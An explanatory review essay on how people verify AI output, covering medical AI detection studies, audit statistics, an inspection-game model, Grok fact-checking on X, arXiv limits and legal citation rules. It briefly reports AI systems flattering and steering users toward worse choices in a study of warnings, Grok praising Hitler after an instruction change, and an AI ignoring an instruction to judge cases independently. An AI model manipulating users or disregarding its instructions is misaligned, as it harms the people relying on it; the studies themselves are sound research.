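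However, detection rates count harmless-looking growths as well as dangerous ones. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients when working without AI but 0.7% when using it. They suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. The *Reply to Henry and East* attributes the difference to small numbers and unmeasured differences between the patients. I find the reply more convincing, because the cancers averaged about two centimetres across and a doctor would have to be very distracted to overlook one that size.

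*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 US veterans' facilities that had AI with 97 that didn't. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell slightly at the others. The researchers say the effect on doctors' own skill is still undetermined.

Nothing comparable seems to exist for people who check AI-written reports or code. Yazan and colleagues recorded people for six questions, and Dissanayake and colleagues for six tasks. Both periods are too short to show whether habits or skills fade over months.

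### When is it right to stop?

People who check less as AI improves may be right to do so. In the earlier example from Lijo, a slow check isn't worth making if fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. But people can't tell the error rate by looking at a draft, so they need some other way of knowing that it is below that threshold.

They can audit a random sample of drafts thoroughly. Suppose they audit *n* drafts and find no errors. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *q*)^*n*. They can rule out, at 95% confidence, any error rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives the highest rate they can't rule out:

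*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Audits without an error | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 352 | 0.85% |
| 1,766 | 0.17% |

Someone who stops checking after twenty good answers could still have an AI that is wrong one time in eight. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 audits, with no errors found, to show that the error rate is below 0.85%. If a missed error cost ten times as much, that threshold would be about a tenth as high, and showing that the rate was below it would take roughly 3,600 audits.

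The last row of the table gives the threshold for the quick AI-assisted check, which is five times as fast as the slow method in the same example. People need about five times as many clean audits before they can give up the quick check, but each audit takes a fifth as long. An audit long enough to have a 95% chance of finding an error takes about 15 minutes with the slow method and 3 with the quick one. Quicker checking makes checking more worthwhile, but showing that it is unnecessary takes about 88 hours in total with either method.

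Auditors who find almost no errors may start to miss errors, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. If they miss 30%, as the radiologists did in the clinic, 352 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%, and it would take around 500 to show that it is below 0.85%. A good AI can also fail the test by bad luck. If it is wrong in 0.4% of drafts, less than half the threshold, it has only a 24% chance of passing 352 audits without an error. After one error, the total number of audits needed rises to about 560.

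The 95% standard is stricter than necessary for deciding whether checking is worthwhile. In Lijo's model, whether to start checking depends on the error rate one expects, not on the highest rate one can't rule out. Someone who initially treated every possible error rate as equally likely would expect a rate of 0.85% after 116 clean audits, and could reasonably stop auditing soon after. Anyone with good evidence about the AI from elsewhere might need fewer audits. But 116 thorough audits are still far more than most people do before trusting a tool.

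A clean record also applies only to the process that produced it, because the calculation treats the audited drafts as a random sample of the drafts still to come. A new model or a new task breaks that assumption. A new model may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one never made, such as misreading a table format the old one handled well. As for new tasks, Anthis and colleagues describe AI's abilities as a "jagged frontier", since models fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some that people find hard. Three hundred clean summaries of sales reports are therefore little evidence that summaries of insurance claims will be clean, even if a person would find both equally easy.

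The old record is still useful. If the previous model was wrong in one draft out of 350, its successor is unlikely to be wrong in half of its drafts, and a smaller sample may be enough to detect a serious decline. But to show again that errors are below 0.85%, without assuming that the models are alike, the team has to audit another 352 drafts. If it gets 20 drafts of one kind a week, that takes almost 18 weeks, and the provider may well replace the model before then.

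## What changes when readers can cheaply check writers?

Unlike a chatbot, a person might take more care over a draft because someone has started checking their work. Forethought's larger hope for AI checking is that people will be more honest once others can easily catch them out. Readers would then have fewer errors to find and less reason to look for them, so the number of checks might not reflect the improvement in the writing at all.

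### An inspection game

Game theorists study this situation with the *inspection game*, which they have also applied to arms control and tax audits. Suppose a consultant writes reports for a client. Careless work saves her effort worth 5. Checking a report costs the client 10. If he uses a careless report unchecked, he loses 100. If he checks it, he notices in time, and she loses 50 because he pays her less or hires someone else.

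If the writer were always careful, the reader would stop checking, and she could then be careless at no risk. If the reader checked everything, the writer would always be careful and his checks would be wasted money. In the only stable outcome, or *equilibrium*, the writer is sometimes careful and the reader sometimes checks, both unpredictably, and neither can do better by changing course.

Let *p* be the share of reports that are careless. Using a report unchecked costs the client 100*p* on average, and checking it costs 10. If the first number were larger he would check everything, and if it were smaller he would check nothing, so in equilibrium the two are equal:

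100*p* = 10, so *p* = 10%

Let *r* be the share of reports he checks. Carelessness gains the consultant 5 and costs her 50*r* on average. These must also be equal:

50*r* = 5, so *r* = 10%

If AI cuts the cost of a check to 1, the client's equation becomes 100*p* = 1, so careless work falls to 1%. The consultant's equation doesn't change, so the client still checks 10% of the reports.

| | Check costs 10 | Check costs 1 |
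| --- | --- | --- |
| Careless reports | 10% | 1% |
| Reports the client checks | 10% | 10% |
| Careless reports he doesn't notice | 9% | 0.9% |
| His average cost per report | 10 | 1 |

In this example, a tenfold cut in the cost of checking removes nine-tenths of the careless work in the long run without increasing the amount of checking. In Lijo's model, cheaper checks can lead to more checking because the error rate of the drafts is fixed. Both results can hold at different times. Just after the cost falls, a tenth of the reports are still careless, so an unchecked report costs the client 10 on average, while a check costs only 1. The client therefore checks everything until the consultant notices and takes more care, then goes back to checking 10% of reports. A firm that measured checking before the new tool arrived and again two years later might wrongly conclude that the tool had changed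 nothing.

In this game, how often the client checks depends only on what the consultant stands to gain and lose. If AI drafting makes carelessness more tempting, so that it saves her 20 instead of 5, he checks 40% of the reports, and 10% of all reports are still careless. A rise in checking may therefore mean that drafts have become easier to produce. Doubling her penalty to 100 halves his checking and, in theory, doesn't change the share of careless reports. Real consultants would probably be careless less often if the penalty were larger.

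Writers can face the same risk of being checked whether all readers check occasionally or a few check everything. Yazan and colleagues found that many people check every answer and many others check none. If one client in ten checks everything and the rest check nothing, a consultant who can't tell them apart faces the same 10% risk of being checked on each report, so the one client's checking also benefits the other nine.

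### When cheap checks don't improve the writing

In this game a check always reveals careless work. Suppose instead the cheap check, which costs 1, reveals it only half the time. Each check then prevents half as much damage, so the share of careless reports doubles to 2%. Each check is also half as likely to catch a careless consultant, so the client has to check 20% of the reports. This is still much better than the old check, which always caught careless work but cost 10.

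False alarms also weaken the incentive to be careful, because a careful writer who expects to be accused anyway gains less from it. The deterrent depends on the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. If an AI flags 90% of careless reports and 40% of careful ones, that difference is 50 percentage points, so the client would have to check twice as often as with a perfect check to deter the consultant equally well. Columbia Journalism Review describes a false alarm on the social network X, where a note wrongly disputed a video of a protest. People publicly accused the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation, although NewsGuard and the BBC both confirmed that the video came from that protest.

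AI systems tend to miss the same kinds of error every time, such as the omissions that every system in Litvak's test overlooked, but these calculations assume that misses are random. The consultant can run the client's AI herself before she sends the report, fix what it finds, and be careless about everything else.

The game also requires a large enough penalty for getting caught. If the consultant lost only 3 when the client caught her, she would gain by being careless even if he checked every report. She would write every report carelessly, and he would check them all. Cheaper checks would save him money but give her no reason to write more carefully.

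Finally, the person who decides whether to check must bear the loss. Suppose the reader is a manager who passes the report on to a customer and bears only 20 of a loss of 100. Half of the reports will then be careless if a check costs 10, and 5% will be if it costs 1.

### Paying people to find errors

The economists Fahn and Li think that many firms are in roughly this manager's position. Before AI, a document's length, polish and coherence were imperfect signs of effort. Now anyone can produce a fluent memo in a minute, so output no longer shows effort. Firms still tend to reward people for the documents they produce. Checking takes time and hardly anyone sees it, so people check too little. Fahn and Li give the example of Deloitte Australia, which agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report that contained apparent AI errors, including citations of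 papers that don't exist.

They recommend that firms count finding a subtle error, or challenging a plausible but wrong conclusion, toward promotion. Without such changes, they expect firms to retreat to work that is easy to specify and measure, leaving employees with narrower and duller jobs.

In the game, paying the manager a bonus of 80 for each careless report she catches would make her act as if the whole loss were hers. Careless work would fall from 50% to 10% with the expensive check and from 5% to 1% with the cheap one. With the cheap check, the bonus would cost the firm very little, because she would catch only one careless report per thousand reports. Such rare catches are also a weakness of the proposal. An employee whose job is to catch errors will have little to show for it once writers take care, and a firm that promotes people for the errors they find may decide it no longer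 needs her.

### Will reputation matter more or less?

Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing that several AI models have verified them. His example checklist says that the factual claims are accurate, the argument is consistent, the central idea is new, and the writing is readable. Mathematicians already work this way with proof-checking programs, as do programmers with software tests. Cunningham expects other fields to follow, with models verifying the citations in legal memos and checking that tax returns comply with each rule. He also suggests asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it.

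Cunningham expects credentials to matter less if readers can check the work directly, because they have less need to know who wrote it. He also quotes the social scientist Ryan Briggs, who thinks a researcher's reputation will matter more in the short to medium term. Briggs expects that people will have too much to read and will want shortcuts, and that junior researchers will suffer most.

Cunningham's own model shows how both could happen. A reader wants to know the quality of a document, *q*, but sees only a mixture of quality and polish:

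*s* = *q* + *p*

When good writers tend to produce more polished documents, polish is a useful guide to quality. If AI lets everyone produce polished documents, polish is a much weaker guide, and readers rely more on the author's reputation. If AI instead makes it easier to observe quality directly, they rely on reputation less.

This example uses invented numbers to show how large these effects could be. Suppose that half of the reports by unknown authors are careful, compared with 90% of those by a well-regarded author. Suppose also that before AI, 80% of careful reports and 20% of careless ones looked polished, and that with AI, 95% of careful reports and 90% of careless ones do. An AI check passes 90% of careful reports and 20% of careless ones.

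| Chance that a report is careful | Unknown author | Well-regarded author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polished, before AI | 80% | 97% |
| Polished, with AI drafting | 51% | 90% |
| Polished, and passes the AI check | 83% | 98% |

AI drafting widens the gap between the two authors from 17 points to 39, as Briggs predicts, but the check narrows it to 15, which fits Cunningham's prediction. The widening Briggs predicts may well come first, because people have adopted AI for drafting faster than they have adopted any standard way of checking.

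The last row holds only if careless authors don't prepare for the check. If they run it themselves and revise until 80% of careless reports pass, an unknown author's report that passes has only a 54% chance of being careful. How much this matters depends on the item being checked. An author who revises until every citation exists has fixed a real fault, but one who rewords the introduction until a model rates the idea as new may have changed nothing of substance. An author could also make up the results, although a reader with cheap AI can rerun the checks.

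Cunningham accepts that some things will remain hard to verify. He expects reputation to matter less for properties that a reader can judge from the document, and more for those that depend on facts about the world. If the consultant says she interviewed forty customers, a reader can use a model to check whether her conclusions follow from the quotations, but not whether she met the customers.

### Asking Grok about strangers' posts

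On X, users can tag the chatbot Grok under any post and ask whether it is true. This is the largest example so far of readers checking writers with little effort. That question was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the site, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity.

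Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 in all languages. Using a broader method, they classified 18% as attempts to verify something. Grok typically answered in under three minutes. About 77% of the users appeared only once, though a random sample of exchanges will miss many people's other requests.

X's older system, Community Notes, is much slower. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and a note appears under the post only if contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Among posts that users had asked Grok about, the first such note took a median of 21 hours to appear. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3% of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. They counted about thirty Grok answers for each post with a note.

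Readers often doubted posts that Grok then confirmed. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true where it gave a clear verdict. When Perplexity could reach a verdict on a sample of the same posts, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Two models can make the same mistake, but it seems likely that a large share of the doubted posts were accurate. Other fact-checkers seldom help the writers of accurate posts. Wack and Warren cite earlier research in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles gave a "true" or "mostly true" verdict, and X doesn't display notes that confirm a post, though volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in the sample. Easy checking can therefore expose careless writers and also reward careful ones, an effect the inspection game leaves out.

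In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew which AI had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats differed in their reactions to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's.

AI checking helps readers only when the verdict is right. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found, with an older model, that AI fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The accuracy of newer systems varies a good deal by product. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots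 mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The charity Full Fact found that several models gave wrong answers about fake content even after it had published articles about that content.

### Do people who post become more careful?

The study that tested GPT-5.4 mini on PolitiFact's claims also found that X users did not detectably post less misleading material after Community Notes corrected them. The study could have missed a small effect, and the corrections came from volunteers rather than a chatbot.

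The result is still what we would expect from the inspection game when there is almost no penalty for getting caught. Someone who posts a false claim may be slightly embarrassed but gain a lot of attention. Grok's answers hurt them even less than a note does, because few people see them. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median reply had 44 views and no likes. A reader who asks Grok learns something, but most of the writer's audience never finds out that anyone asked. Forethought's proposal to show notes to every reader would at least increase the penalty for a false post.

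Invented citations still reach the courts, even though lawyers should be easier to deter because they face penalties and their opponents have a reason to check their citations. This is partly because a penalty deters only people who know that their work might be wrong, and Schwartz didn't know that his might be.

AI checking may also be replacing human checking. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's launch to estimate how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate. Three months is a short basis for a forecast, and Indicator says the programme was already declining gently. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users asked Grok about a post and whether the post later received a helpful note.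 But they compared posts with one another, so their result can't rule out a general loss of interest among volunteers.

X has also let AI contributors write notes since September 2025, and their share of the notes rated helpful rose from 11% in December to about 18% in early January. People still rate these notes before they appear. If the raters leave as well, X will lose a check that does not depend on a model's judgement.

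### Research papers

Cunningham suspects that models are relatively better as referees than as authors, which would help unknown researchers. Two economics societies have begun to act on this idea by adding the review tool Refine.ink to their submission process. Litvak's test with planted errors suggests that such tools catch many faults that authors could fix before a human referee sees the paper.

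So far, though, the supply of papers has grown faster than the capacity to examine them. Volunteer moderators screen submissions to arXiv, the largest site where researchers post papers before or without peer review. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions more than doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

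On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited how many papers each person can submit. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out good practice for using AI. According to Avasthi (2026), who opposes the policy, each person may make two submissions a month and have three active at a time, and rejected papers count toward the limit. Such a limit affects only the most prolific authors.

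Avasthi objects that arXiv has limited the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can spare. Researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, and she considers this work human science because people still choose the questions and judge the answers. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) describes the opposing worry that AI is rapidly increasing low-quality output. The submission figures can't settle this disagreement because they count good and bad papers alike. They do show that, at arXiv, AI has so far added more to the writing of papers than to their screening.

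A second model of Cunningham's shows what is lost when that happens. Suppose that one new idea in ten is worth 100, the rest are worth nothing, and only a check can tell them apart. A reader checks ideas one at a time until a good one turns up. If a check costs 8, having 20 ideas instead of 5 raises the expected gain, after paying for the checks, from about 8 to 18. If a check costs 1, the gain rises from about 37 to 79. If a check costs more than 10, no idea is worth checking, so extra ideas add nothing. More papers therefore benefit readers much more if they can sort them with little effort, which arXiv's volunteers can't yet do.

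In inspection-game terms, the limit is partly a penalty, because an author whose weak paper fails moderation has used half of the month's allowance. That should make careless submissions less attractive even if moderators check no more papers than before. The limit also restricts careful authors who have three good papers in one month.

### Who decides what is true?

If millions of readers check claims by asking a few models, the companies behind those models gain influence over what people believe. Some writers welcome the likely result, which is that experts regain influence. Roper, in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes at length from a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Dan Williams, who argues that social media shifted power from experts and established gatekeepers to the public, and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". AI companies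 make money by offering expert-level answers, and they risk lawsuits and bad publicity if their products spread dangerous falsehoods. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) mentions a *Financial Times* article that found some support for this view in data from a large American election survey.

Dan Williams doesn't equate expert opinion with truth. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports his own reservations that experts are often wrong and that people may end up with a narrower range of views.

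The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, a magazine essay, argues that AI models may give people a shared set of facts again, though not necessarily true ones. Only a few companies can afford to train the leading models, and they use similar texts and hire from the same small group of researchers. The models' mistakes also tend towards mainstream opinion. In 2025, Grok's developer, xAI, instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI had to reverse many of the changes. The essay treats this as evidence that models are hard to turn against mainstream liberal views, but it is also evidence that one company can damage a fact-checker used by millions in less than a week.

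Roper doubts that AI companies have any interest in challenging the powerful, and points out that Google has tested rewriting news headlines without asking the publishers. A reader who checks a claim against a search result might then see the search company's version of it.

In *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, Richard Williams (2026) objects to making any single authority the judge of what is misinformation. An AI's designers can't know that it has correctly identified misinformation unless they know its method is reliable, and they can't know the method is reliable unless they know that what it identified was misinformation. Expert consensus doesn't solve this, because experts agree mostly on the easier questions and their consensus can change. Williams would treat AI as one fallible source among many, alongside journalists, podcasters and campaign groups who publicly challenge one another.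 People who know an audience can also explain to it why a claim is false, which deleting a post doesn't do. He admits that dishonest commentators can win trust by the same methods as honest ones.

The circularity he describes is most serious for disputed political claims. Elsewhere there is often independent evidence to test a checker against, such as the correct answers in Nusrat's dose calculations. Most of his argument also concerns AI that deletes or demotes posts, whereas a reader who asks Grok a question doesn't silence anyone. Still, the decline of Community Notes is a reason to take the worry seriously, because human checkers can disappear without any censorship if their audience goes elsewhere.

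In *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, Asmolov (2026) fears that several central authorities will emerge, each with its own facts. DeepSeek's Chinese model avoids topics that are politically sensitive in China, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censor the war in Ukraine. Russia already sponsors an international fact-checking network and has begun drafting a ban on Western models. If each country's citizens check the news with a national model, more checking could make them disagree more with people in other countries. Asmolov would rather have AI present competing interpretations and their assumptions than issue verdicts, but he insists that this doesn't make every claim equally valid.

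That works better for a dispute about who is to blame for a war than for a question about when a bridge collapsed. To settle a factual question like the second, a reader needs an answer and a source, and most of Grok's answers didn't name a source.

The evidence on whether models are converging or dividing is mixed. The Argument describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek expressed similar liberal values across several languages, but agreement on values doesn't show that models would agree on the facts about a war. On X, Republicans were more likely to ask Grok for fact-checks and Democrats to ask Perplexity, which looks like the start of a split. Yet both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, and they flatly contradicted each other on only 13.6% of the posts both rated.

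Checking becomes less effective when all readers use the same model. A writer who knows they do needs to satisfy only that model, and any error it misses will get past every reader. Readers who use different models, or who open the original source, are harder to prepare for.

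## Which ways of organising checks work?

People who are told to check AI output still have to decide what to check, when, and how carefully. Employers and software designers can make some of these decisions for them. They can have people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, ask the AI for output that is easy to check, attach warnings to doubtful answers, plant errors to keep reviewers alert, or require a particular check before anyone uses the work. The evidence is strongest for output that people can test or compare with a source, and mixed for measures that make people stop and think.

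### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Hospitals and airlines used them long before chatbots, as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on AI advice with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to choose an ingredient first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it.

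On questions the AI got wrong, 49% of people working without it picked the right ingredient to replace. Only 8% did so if they saw the AI's suggestion straight away, compared with 27% if they had to go through a forcing step first. The forcing step recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. It made no difference to average accuracy across all the questions, and people rated the versions that had it as more complex. People tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they said they would like to use their version often, so a firm that chose its software by asking employees which they liked might choose badly.

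Newer experiments are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the five. Before making a final judgement, some people had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. None of these groups accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who answered no questions. The what-if group accepted it most often, although users thought those questions more helpful. The assumptions group did best in the simple comparison, but was less accurate than people with no questions after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. It is hard to recommend either set of questions on this evidence.

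The two studies may differ because people used the pause differently. In the meal task, they could work out their own answer. In the writing tasks, they could already see the AI's plan and draft, and they answered questions about the plan.

In a randomised trial, having doctors work out their own answers before consulting an AI had little effect on their final scores. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start, and the other gave its own answers first. The group that started with the AI scored 85%, and the group that answered first scored 82%, up from 75% for its initial answers. The difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance, but the group that started with the AI did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

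This is weak evidence against deciding first, because the AI alone scored close to 90%, so the doctors rarely needed protection from bad advice. Deciding first should matter more when the AI is often wrong and the person is often right. It also took little time. It added about a minute to cases that lasted ten and a half minutes on average. If we leave out doctors who didn't follow the procedure, it added a minute and a half.

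The trial also suggests that an AI's second opinion is less independent when people include their own answer in the request, as they usually do. Doctors who decided first pasted their diagnoses into the chat along with the case. The AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering them, but apparently didn't. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI hadn't seen a doctor's answers, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. Someone who wants an independent opinion would therefore do better to write down an answer first but keep it out of the prompt.

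### Outputs built to be checked

Many AI systems explain their answers in the hope that people will notice bad reasoning. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person verify the answer. For example, a reader can check an AI's answer to a factual question if the explanation includes a sentence from a trusted source that answers it. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a hotel review fake shows something about the AI, but doesn't let the reader check whether the review is fake.

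They compare good explanations to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. Finding a colouring can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each link.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were public, and the sorting required judgement. For example, they counted written reasons as checkable for trivia questions but not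 for logic problems.

Even a mediocre AI can help if its answers are easy to check. Suppose an employee takes ten minutes to find the contract clause that settles a question, and gets it right 80% of the time. An AI finds the right clause only 60% of the time, but she can check its answer in one minute. If she accepts the AI's right answers and works out the rest herself, she will be right on 60% of questions plus 80% of the remaining 40%, or 92%. Her average time falls from ten minutes to five. This assumes that her check never fails and that the questions the AI gets wrong are no harder for her than the others.

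Some answers can't come with such evidence. If the AI reports that a contract has no penalty clause, the reader has no passage to open. Fok and Weld note a similar limit in mazes, where finding that one route goes through a wall doesn't rule out other routes. Claims that something is missing therefore need a different check, such as searching the contract or reading it in full.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that shows evidence before the answer. The interface answers questions about food and disease from a database of relationships that software extracted from over 155,000 scientific papers. The user first sees a summary of the retrieved evidence and a diagram linking foods, chemicals and diseases. To reveal the answer, she has to tick a box saying that she has reviewed the evidence. She can also open the sentence that a link was extracted from, correct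 the search and run it again.

The researchers designed it after watching five people use an ordinary chatbot with tables of evidence beside it. Those people mostly read the answer first, then looked for entries that matched it. After checking "a couple of strings of information", one person decided that an answer looked right.

Six food scientists then tried the new interface. One traced a thin set of results to a search for "pulmonary heart disease" instead of heart disease in general. The same person doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric, and found that the source described researchers injecting curcumin into the berries. But another participant found the delayed answer confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. The study shows how people can find errors this way, but with six users and no comparison group, it can't show whether they find more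 of them. The scientist also caught the blueberry error only because they knew enough to be suspicious. The researchers point out that the interface gives no clue about relevant information that the search didn't retrieve and the user doesn't know.

Without special software, people can ask a model for checkable output, such as a calculation in a spreadsheet with live formulas or an edited document with every change marked. Marked changes also make it easier to spot what MIDAS calls voice drift, where an AI rewords an argument so that it reads better but means something slightly different. MIDAS advises researchers to write a rough version of important passages first, so they can compare their own reasoning with the AI's.

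### Warnings and disclaimers

A notice that AI can make mistakes is easy to add, but it appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it does not help the reader decide which to check. Telling people to always check has the same weakness, because someone with forty answers and time to check five still has to guess which five.

This may be why general warnings had such weak effects in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In one study, advice about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Descriptions of where a particular AI tended to fail worked better, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Kelley and colleagues found that people prefer a prompt to double-check over a general warning, but such a prompt may not tell them what to check.

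*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a disclaimer with highlighting the parts of an answer that had high model uncertainty. On questions that asked for a numerical estimate, both made people less likely to adopt the AI's number outright. That helps only if adoption falls more for wrong numbers than for right ones. The researchers also tested law-school admission questions, and warned that what works on one task may not work on another.

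Warnings can work when they vary with the case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other doctors, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

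The ratings came from three other AI models, so they were in effect an AI second opinion that doctors could take in at a glance. This may work less well outside the trial, because a person planted the errors, and other models may detect those more easily than the mistakes they tend to make themselves. The doctors received the benchmark score and the ratings together, so we can't tell which helped.

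The timing of a check may also matter. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made decisions while chatting with an AI that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. Without warnings, they followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. When a second AI displayed a warning during the conversation, which they could dismiss, the figure fell to 53.7%. Half of the people without warnings chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the warnings.

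Another group saw the same warnings but had to write a reply to each one. They followed the AI 63% of the time, not significantly different from the rate in either of the other groups. Writing the replies took effort but had no clear benefit. The experiment concerned manipulation, so warnings might do less against an honest but wrong answer.

### Planted errors and random audits

People miss more errors when errors are rare, so one remedy is to make them more common. Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and alerts screeners when they miss one. Laboratory work gives some support for the idea. In experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets, and feedback on every answer, helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

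A firm could do the same with AI-written drafts by planting mistakes before review and removing any that the reviewer misses. If a team reviews 200 drafts a month, two of which contain a real error, and the reviewer misses 30% of errors, 0.6 real errors a month get through. If planting errors in ten more drafts made the reviewer alert enough to miss only 18%, that number would fall to 0.36. If each escaped error causes 600 minutes of later work, the firm would save 144 minutes a month. Planting, tracking and removing ten errors at ten minutes each would take 100 minutes, so the net saving would be 44 minutes a month, and much more where errors cause more work. But the fall from 30% to 18% is an assumption based on searches of pictures, and reading a report may be different.

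Planted errors also show how much a reviewer misses, which nobody can learn from the errors she reports. Software engineers call this *error seeding*. Suppose she finds 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, and seven real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the drafts contained about ten real errors (7/0.7), and she missed about three. This estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted errors her true catch rate could be anywhere between about 46% and 88%. It will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than real ones, as a hastily swapped digit probably is.

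Reviewers should know that the firm plants errors, even if they don't know where. Otherwise, the practice could look like a trap, and a reviewer might treat a real error as another test. The firm also needs a reliable record of the errors it plants, since a forgotten one could reach a customer.

Random audits of approved drafts avoid that danger. They measure the errors people miss, but find very few if the drafts are nearly always right. MIDAS suggests that researchers do this on a small scale by picking five citations from AI-assisted writing and comparing each with its source. Finding two bad citations would be a strong warning, but five clean checks can't rule out even a 45% error rate.

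### Rules that require a check

The legal profession has some of the clearest rules. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The rule is decades older than ChatGPT, and judges can punish lawyers who break it. The fine in *Mata v. Avianca* was based mainly on this rule. Rule 11 makes a named person responsible but does not define "reasonable inquiry".

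In a 2024 opinion on generative AI, the American Bar Association said that lawyers need to verify or review its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The opinion isn't binding, but state authorities can discipline lawyers under the professional conduct rules it interprets. Varying the check this way allows a lighter one for a brainstormed list of arguments than for a citation, but a lawyer who trusts the tool too much could decide that a light check is enough.

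In *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London said lawyers who do research with AI have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before using them. Courts can enforce this duty with public criticism, orders to pay costs and referral to the regulator, or in the worst cases with contempt proceedings or referral to the police. The court also said guidance alone was not enough, and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical measures.

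The English rule is the most useful of the three for someone deciding what to do because it specifies what evidence to check, so asking a second chatbot does not satisfy it. None of this shows that such rules reduce errors, and invented cases have continued to reach courts that punish their use. But Blanchard and colleagues note that courts have treated invented citations as failures of professional verification, so lawyers can't easily blame the software.

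By contrast, some rules only require people to disclose that AI was involved. Blanchard and colleagues describe Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to tell users about AI and make AI-generated content identifiable. Such disclosure may prompt a reader to check, but doesn't oblige anyone to.

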